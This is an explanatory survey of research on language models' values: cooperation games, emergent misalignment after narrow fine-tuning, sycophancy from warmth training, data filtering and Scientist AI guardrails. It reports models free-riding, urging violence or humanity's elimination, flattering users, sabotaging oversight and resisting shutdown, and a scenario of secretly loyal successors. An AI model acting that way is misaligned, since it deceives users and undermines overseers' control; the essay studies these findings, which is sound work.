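In a *public goods game*, players choose between keeping their money and putting it into a project that benefits everyone. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a version with four players who start with 100 points each. The project doubles the points put in and splits them evenly among all four players, including any who put in nothing.

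If $k$ of the other three players contribute, a player who also contributes ends up with

$$\frac{2 \times 100\,(k+1)}{4} = 50(k+1)$$

points, while a player who keeps the 100 points ends up with $100 + 50k$.

| Other players who contribute | Points from contributing | Points from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, so keeping them always leaves that player 50 points better off. But if everyone keeps their points, each player ends up with 100 instead of the 200 they would have had if everyone had contributed.

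A player that contributes loses 50 points, and the other three gain 150 between them. A player that values the others' points at $w$ times its own should therefore contribute if $150w > 50$, or $w > 1/3$. Fairly modest concern for the others is enough, but a selfish player in a single round should contribute nothing.

### Does longer reasoning make models selfish?

Li and Shirado compared four ordinary language models with four *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each model played each game 100 times. The researchers gave the models no goal and told them that everything else, including future interaction, was uncertain. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chose whether to keep 100 points or give them to the other, who would then receive 200.

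| Ordinary model / reasoning version | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

The reasoning versions also gave away less when they could split 100 points with a partner who had none. For example, GPT-4o gave 49.6 points on average and o1 gave 42.0.

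The two models in most of these pairs may differ in more than reasoning, since developers train them differently. Claude is a cleaner comparison because the researchers only switched its extended thinking on or off, and it shows by far the smallest drop. However, when Li and Shirado had GPT-4o itself reason in 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. One of its plans ended with a step about ensuring self-interest, which nobody had asked for.

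In a repeated version of the game, groups of four o1 models cooperated about 20% of the time over ten rounds and earned 740 points on average, while groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. Unlike the higher-scoring Warwick students in Proto's experiment, the reasoning models did not learn to cooperate for profit. Those students played in pairs, though, and a player in a group of four can't withhold cooperation from one cheat without also hurting the other two.

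Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave the models a way to punish cheats. Seven agents played 15 rounds, starting each round with 20 tokens. They first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't, then decided how much to contribute to their group's project. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members, so in a full group of seven, each token returned about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. Agents in the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

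| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| People in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

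The ordinary models again contributed more than the reasoning models. o1-mini explained one of its choices by writing that free-riding was the best way to maximize its personal gain. But o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased, which conflicts with the paper's title. The high-effort figure comes from a single run in which the agents swung between giving a lot and giving almost nothing, so it isn't strong evidence either way. DeepSeek-V3, which almost never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, gave most of its tokens in this game. A model's behavior in one game is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another.

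#### Newer models

The pattern looks much weaker in more recent models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated almost equally often with and without explicit reasoning (39.3% and 39.8%). Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its reasoning version 26.5%.

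A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Over several generations of Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Both companies' models presumably improved at reasoning during this time, so reasoning alone can't explain the opposite trends. The models differed much less in skills such as coordinating with a partner.

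Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate, 71.5%. The gap between that and GPT-5 Nano's 1.5% is hard to interpret because the larger models played only against fixed strategies, usually once per condition, while the smaller ones also played one another. Affonso attributes the differences between developers mainly to how they train their models after pretraining. That is likely, but the companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check.

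The final round is more revealing than the averages because the number of rounds was known in advance, so a player that cooperated only for future benefit should have defected in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro, much like Hume's knave, cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, whereas people in such games usually cooperate 10–20% of the time in the final round.

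Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake. It might instead have learned to return favours regardless of when the game ends. It cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated but 4.5% of the time after its partner defected, which looks more like fairness than concern for the partner's score.

### Changing values with a narrow set of examples

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for getting rid of humanity. On eight questions chosen to bring out such answers, about 20% of its replies were misaligned, compared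 with none from the original model. Betley's group called this *emergent misalignment* and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026.

Two controls had almost no such effect: fine-tuning on secure code, and fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching a class on security. So the insecure code alone wasn't responsible, and what it implied about the assistant that wrote it also mattered.

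In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions didn't produce it. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when a grader rewarded a reasoning model for bad advice. Because a reward is a number and contains no text to copy, Wang and colleagues suspect that training drew on something already in the model.

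#### What happens to ability

If fine-tuning simply made a model worse at everything, harmful answers would tell us little about its values. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore measured both. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. If a model misbehaved at a rate of $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its score was

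$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A model that went from 20% to 60% would score $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, because it would have moved halfway to the worst possible rate. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. Capability is the average change on three tests covering science questions, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Anti-human sentiment | Change in capability, percentage points |
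|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.462 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.354 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.235 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.241 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.254 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.244 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.066 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B all behaved clearly worse after training, while their test scores hardly changed. Fine-tuning the models on good answers to the same prompts barely affected their behaviour. This is fairly direct evidence that training can change the values a model expresses without reducing its intelligence, at least as short tests measure it.

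Ministral's large score may partly reflect its loss of ability. Most of the models gave more incoherent answers after fine-tuning, and Domingues and colleagues excluded those answers from the behaviour scores. Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted only because the fine-tuning method can't reach much of its unusual architecture. Averaged across these models, fine-tuning on the insecure code that started this research produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, although it did make the models more discriminatory.

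Misalignment rates also depend on how the answers are scored. Another language model usually judges them. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers in several reasonable ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but odd material. Unpopular tastes in art and design led to 5.9% misaligned answers, and crude toilet humour to 4.5%. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned bad values. Some reported rates are much higher. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% in models with narrow training in medicine, finance and sports.

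### Why would bad code make a model malicious?

The best-known explanation is that language models learn characters. Text is easier to predict if you can tell what sort of person wrote it, so pretraining may teach a model to imitate many kinds of people. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), some researchers think later training builds the helpful assistant from parts of these characters. Fine-tuning on bad answers would then make a different character more likely.

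A toy calculation shows how a few narrow examples could do this. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant slips insecure code to an unsuspecting user 80% of the time, and a helpful one does so by mistake 10% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.1 = 8$, so after four examples they are

$$\frac{8^4}{999} \approx 4.1,$$

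or about 4 to 1 that the assistant is malicious. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, both characters would supply it equally often, and the odds would stay where they were. That is what Betley's control found. Fine-tuning doesn't literally calculate odds, and real models need far more than four examples, but the logic is similar.

The calculation leaves out a third character, the careless programmer who means well. Such a person would also write insecure code, and a model that imitated them would be sloppy but harmless. The account doesn't yet explain why models so often imitate a malicious one instead.

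The models' internal activity suggests that something like a villainous persona is involved. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million recurring patterns, or *features*, and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. References to a "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some misaligned models.

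Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar with four other models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web pages for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns for four character traits formed within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining. These patterns could still largely steer the model after later training.

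Jeremiah Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that fine-tuning wears away the good behaviour instilled by earlier training. Wang and colleagues have some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version did. That model had still learned to be helpful, though, so fine-tuning could have worn away that behaviour. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each account have used different models and data, and that nobody has properly tested the accounts against one another.

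Misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, and found that only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The model had probably kept its moral knowledge but stopped acting on it, since it's hard to believe that it could relearn morality from 120 pieces of code.

If the account of learned characters is right, a model can easily switch to bad values because people have written so much about bad people. A fictional villain usually understands others well and takes a strong interest in hurting them. Byrnes's callous AI and the second laboratory scientist, by contrast, are indifferent to others.

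### Does friendliness cost accuracy?

Developers can instead train a model to be warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations and had the chatbots' replies rewritten with more empathy and validation but the same content. They fine-tuned five models on these conversations, then asked the models questions with known answers.

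| Questions | Increase in errors, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points, rising to 11.9 when the user also mentioned feeling sad and 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer. Scores on MMLU, the general exam, and GSM8K, the arithmetic problems, mostly held up, though the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

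Any fine-tuning can make a model less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13, and they consistently made fewer errors than the warm models. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that instructing two models to be warm had a similar but less consistent effect than training them to be warm. When users stated a false belief, error rates rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other.

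Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, think the training data causes these declines. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations, once with the replies rewritten to be warm and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies often did as much damage or more. In one model, it cut the arithmetic score from 0.39 to 0.25, while training on the warm replies raised it slightly to 0.41. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models performed worse because casual conversations are so unlike exam questions.

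This is a good reason not to blame warmth for every error, but the comparison is imperfect because the original replies came from an old version of ChatGPT, and rewriting them may also have improved them. Shi and colleagues' other experiment gives less support to the claim in their title. They built a smaller training set that resembled the tests, and training on warm replies from it did little harm to arithmetic or general truthfulness. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm version scored worse than the original in all three models (0.27 against 0.50, 0.22 against 0.31, and 0.55 against 0.68). A version that used warmth only where it suited the subject did better than the warm version each time.

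Warmth probably makes models somewhat more willing to tell people what they want to hear, although the size of the effect depends on how developers add it. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models to *sound* caring, so their results don't show that caring about people makes a mind less accurate. A colleague who cared about the chemist would tell her about the reagent even if she was having a bad day. A model that reassures her instead because she seems upset has learned something closer to seeking approval.

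### Are the models only playing a part?

A model's behavior in a game can differ from what it says about its values, and both can differ from what it would do with someone's safety at stake. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Asking them only about their values would have missed this, because they gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions afterwards.

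Games at least require a choice, but critics doubt that the choice reveals much. The model is told that it is in a study, and its points buy nothing. Its training data also includes a lot of game theory, in which keeping the money is the correct answer to a one-round public goods problem. Developers train reasoning models heavily on problems with correct answers, so o1 may have treated the game as an exam question, while GPT-4o may have acted as a nice participant would. If so, neither result would show how the model treats people when it is doing a job.

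Gupta and colleagues make this objection about misalignment research in general. The same behaviour can come from role-play, confusion about the instructions, a habit of finishing tasks or a goal of the model's own. Their example is models that sabotaged attempts to shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated and found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

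One reply is that a model playing a harmful character can do as much harm as one with harmful motives. If a company's model plays a ruthless negotiator, suppliers lose the same amount of money whether or not the model has ruthless motives. The objection that the model is only playing a character also applies to good behaviour. If the ordinary helpful assistant is a learned character too, its kindness is as much a performance as a villain's malice. The practical question is whether the model keeps playing the same character when the situation changes.

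Evidence is mixed on whether models cooperate consistently when the wording changes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues replaced their formal instructions with a story, and Llama still mostly cooperated while o1-mini still mostly didn't. That is reassuring, but they tested only one change of wording in two models. Affonso planned to test different cover stories but never did so at scale. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models playing a public goods game often stopped cooperating sooner when the instructions were in Vietnamese rather than English, a difference that would seem very strange in a person.

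Fine-tuning can also leave a model with a character that appears only in certain situations. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Jan Dubiński and others in which attempts to fix emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed the usual tests, then misbehaved when something in the prompt resembled their original training. To find out what such a model is disposed to do, researchers would have to test it in many different settings, including some it couldn't distinguish from ordinary use, and make it give up progressively more to behave well. The last round of Affonso's games did this in a limited way, because cooperating meant giving up points with no prospect of a later benefit.

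## Attempts to build capable systems that know little about people

Fine-tuning can change how a model treats people, but by then the model has learned a great deal about them. Some researchers would rather build a system that never learns much about people. A system that doesn't know what its operators believe can't plan to mislead them, and one that doesn't know what flatters or frightens people will be bad at manipulating them. These researchers would deliberately build something like the first laboratory scientist, which is excellent at chemistry but can't tell what the chemist thinks is in her rack.

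In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argued for building capable systems that know little about people. They use *human model* to mean anything in a system that represents what people prefer or how they think, such as a component that predicts which answers people will approve of. Most safety proposals rely on human models because nobody can write down everything people care about, so a machine has to learn it from them.

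### Checking the work of a system that knows its examiner

Their main argument is about audits. Suppose a city asks an AI to design a transit system, and engineers review the design before anyone lays track. Say that 20% of the designs the AI might produce are good, and that the engineers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. The share of approved designs that are good is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69.$$

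If the AI also knows what engineers look for, and its bad designs therefore pass 80% of the time, the share falls to 0.22, although the engineers are just as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares with past exam papers instead of studying the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of knowledge.

Ignorance of people doesn't remove the problem completely. If engineers reject a strange design and adjust the AI until they like what it produces, they are still selecting for designs that get past them. The simulated robot hand that hovered between the ball and the camera fooled its judges without knowing what they could see. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this point, but they expect this selection pressure to be weaker when it acts only between versions of a system and not inside the system.

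They also worry about mistakes in building the system. Human modelling, they write, is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error might turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. They give the example of a sign error that makes a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal. A system meant to solve puzzles would then be useless, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would use its knowledge of those preferences to frustrate them.

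### Which capacities the proposals remove

Kumar and Garrabrant asked for more engineering work on systems without human models, but did not offer a finished design. They suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video.

In 2020, Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, outlined a more specific version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. It might predict how proteins fold or help develop nanotechnology, which could be very valuable even if it could do nothing else. Unlike AlphaZero, it could learn from the many scientific problems and solutions that people have already written down.

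Hubinger saw several difficulties. A STEM AI might build another AI that does think about people. It might also develop goals that conflict with ours, since a system doesn't need to understand people to compete with them for resources. And it couldn't help make other AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about what people want. It could therefore speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the research needed to make it safer.

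*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world, so removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of it. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can only estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. One part generates theories that would explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions.

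They want to use it partly as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems are about to do. It would consider every plausible theory $T_i$ and average the risk:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_i P(T_i)\,P(\text{harm} \mid T_i).$$

Suppose a laboratory robot proposes to move the toxic reagent into the chemist's rack. The guardrail assigns a 70% probability that somebody has told her about the move, in which case the risk is 1%, and a 30% probability that nobody has, in which case it is 40%. The overall risk is $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.127$, or about 13%, so a cautious laboratory would stop the robot. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 1%.

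The guardrail can do this calculation only because it has theories about what the chemist knows. So Scientist AI includes knowledge about people, and Bengio and colleagues say it could model them scientifically.

| Proposal | Theory of mind and moral knowledge | Goals | What it would be good at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems without human models | Removed as far as possible | Allowed | Tasks that people can specify exactly |
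| STEM AI | Removed | Not necessarily removed | Science, engineering and mathematics |
| Scientist AI | Kept | Removed | Explanation and prediction |

All three are designed without social motivation or moral concern. Scientist AI resembles the second laboratory scientist in not caring about the chemist, but it has no wish to finish the afternoon's run and so no reason to endanger her.

A user could easily undo this safety by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out each answer and reporting the results. The whole arrangement would then be an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest using another copy to screen questions and answers, but say laws and treaties would also be needed. As of early 2025, researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only on narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than leading language models.

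### Filtering the training text

The most direct way to keep a language model ignorant of a subject is to remove that subject from its pretraining text. Developers have tried this mainly with dangerous technical knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did it with biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the subject and listed their key terms, such as "pathogen".
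2. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms.
3. In the stricter version, the researchers removed everything the program had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small classifier double-checked the flagged documents from the final stage, and the researchers removed only 4.96% of documents there.

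They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. When tested by rating each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the biology that had been filtered out. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because those are easier to guess. On the original version of the multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The filtered models' scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably fall.

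The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the effect of the filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models could still use the missing facts when they were supplied, answering well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer.

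Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data instead. They filtered individual tokens so that they could keep the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored about as well as chance on two medical exams. It was slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. It predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, and the resulting model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

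#### A skill that survived

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. It planned to let anyone download the model and didn't want to release the best hacking tool available. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that material on hacking had ended up in the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed it from both and kept the material on general programming.

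The model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Failures doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model could clearly still hack. It succeeded about four times out of five and, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

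The difference from *Deep Ignorance* probably comes from what the developers were trying to remove. A model that has never read the facts about which mutations help a virus spread can't easily work them out. But hacking is largely a use of programming skill. Somebody who understands a program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it, so removing the hacking manuals leaves most of the skill in place.

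### Why people are harder to remove than viruses

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to filter social or psychological knowledge out of a language model's pretraining text. The closest experiments either removed a different subject or disabled part of a model that had already learned from ordinary text, as the one with the removable social expert did.

The first obstacle is that nearly everything people write is partly about people. A list of words about viruses flags under a tenth of documents, but a list that included "want", "think" and "believe" would flag most of them. A laboratory notebook may record that someone left a note so the night shift wouldn't open the valve, and a mathematics paper may explain what earlier authors hoped to prove and where they went wrong.

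This matters even if the filter is very good. Suppose a filter catches 99% of what it should in a training set of 500 billion words. It will miss 5 million words about a technical subject that makes up 0.1% of the text, but 1.5 billion words that reveal something about how people think if those make up 30%. These percentages are invented for illustration. A child may hear something like 100 million words by the early teens, so 1.5 billion words is about 15 childhoods' worth. Language models learn less from each word than children do, and the remaining text would be scattered and odd, but there would still be a lot of it.

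Real filters also make more mistakes than that. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the test labels on 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added errors. Developers can compensate by removing everything doubtful, but then the model does worse on the subjects they wanted to keep.

Models can also reconstruct a subject from traces of it in their training data. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 was trained on English documents but picked up some basic French from the few that quoted a sentence or two of it. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar point about puzzles, which contain information about their designers. For example, thousands of exam questions with tempting wrong answers give a model evidence about the mistakes people make. Theory of mind may be more like hacking than virology in this respect, because it relies heavily on general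 skills such as keeping track of objects.

The last obstacle is that a useful assistant has to follow instructions. If a chemist asks for "the same thing but less smelly", the system has to work out which thing she means, how much smell she will tolerate and what she won't give up to reduce it. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that they don't see how to turn vague requests into exact ones without modelling the person who made them. Developers could ask people to write exact specifications, as they already do for computer-checked proofs. This is a serious option in mathematics, but it's hard to imagine running a hospital that way. Otherwise, developers have to train the model on conversations, which restores some of the information about people that the filter removed.

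### What an ignorant system would fail to notice

If a developer overcame all this and built a system that was brilliant at chemistry but knew nothing about people, it would never lie to its colleagues. But it would also move the toxic reagent into the rack, because it wouldn't know that anyone would object or need a warning. Deception and consideration both depend on knowing about people, so removing that knowledge removes both. Instructions can't easily replace it, because most of what people want from a machine is too obvious to them to mention, just as nobody tells a new colleague not to clear a bench by throwing away other people's samples.

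Part of this problem can be fixed without teaching the system psychology. It could learn from chemistry and biology that a reagent burns skin, and learn to keep such substances away from anywhere a hand might go. Kumar and Garrabrant also mention work on *impact measures*, which penalise a system for changing things it didn't need to change. A laboratory could also forbid the system to touch anything itself and have a person review its plans. These precautions would probably have saved the chemist. They would help much less with harms that depend on what someone thinks or has agreed to, such as publishing her results before she is ready or testing a drug on volunteers who have misunderstood the risks.

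If human reviewers correct the system's reasoning, their corrections also teach it what reviewers notice. Developers may therefore have to choose between a system that knows little about people and one that people supervise closely.

A system that knows little about a subject may still be able to detect when it needs help, and Rathi and Radford found something like this for medicine. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others, and the model that had never seen medical terms declined about twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered model did. They think it had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They explain that this wouldn't work for toxic language because it mostly consists of ordinary words in hurtful combinations. The same is true of social situations. "She left it in the rack before lunch" contains no unusual words, so nothing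 would alert the system that the sentence matters.

Experiments with toxic text support the objection more directly. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on text without harmful content were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour after safety training. The researchers in those studies suspected that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of general tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, but not of precise facts that appear in a few documents. Consideration for others is surely a general tendency, so their success with biology gives little reason to expect filtering to produce it.

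Kumar and Garrabrant say that a system should model people either very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling them is a good idea. Filtering seems likely to produce something in between. This could be worse than either extreme, because a partly filtered model might still learn that people like praise, which takes little understanding, while missing the subtler things they mind.

### Stories about AI and the behaviour of AI

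In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the related idea that models behave badly partly because their training text contains so much about AI behaving badly. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on different text. For one, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. For two others, they kept all the text and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a serious temptation and either gave in or resisted.

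The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two options. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models picked the bad option. The added documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, but not the second.

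| Training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, so in this case ignorance was better than ordinary text, but adding good examples helped far more. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of these examples the AI considers the bad option and explains why it won't take it, whereas the filtered model had hardly encountered such situations and probably didn't know what was at stake. A model that guessed at random would pick the bad option half the time, so the 45% may reflect confusion as much as bad values, though confusion is a less likely explanation for the 9%.

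The effect lasted through later training. All four models received the same training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples picked the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model that had read extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has seen plenty of it, which fits the results on toxic text. The good examples lowered average scores on general tests by 2–4 percentage points.

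These models were small. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than resisting a real temptation, and the answers may show only what the model expects an AI assistant to do. The good examples didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned it on harmful material. The filter removed text about AI but kept text about people, so the filtered model still knew what people believe and want.

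Even so, filtering out stories of AI systems behaving badly added little once a model had read about AI systems that understood a temptation and turned it down. If the same is true of social knowledge, a developer who wanted a considerate AI chemist would do better to add examples of consideration than to remove text about people.
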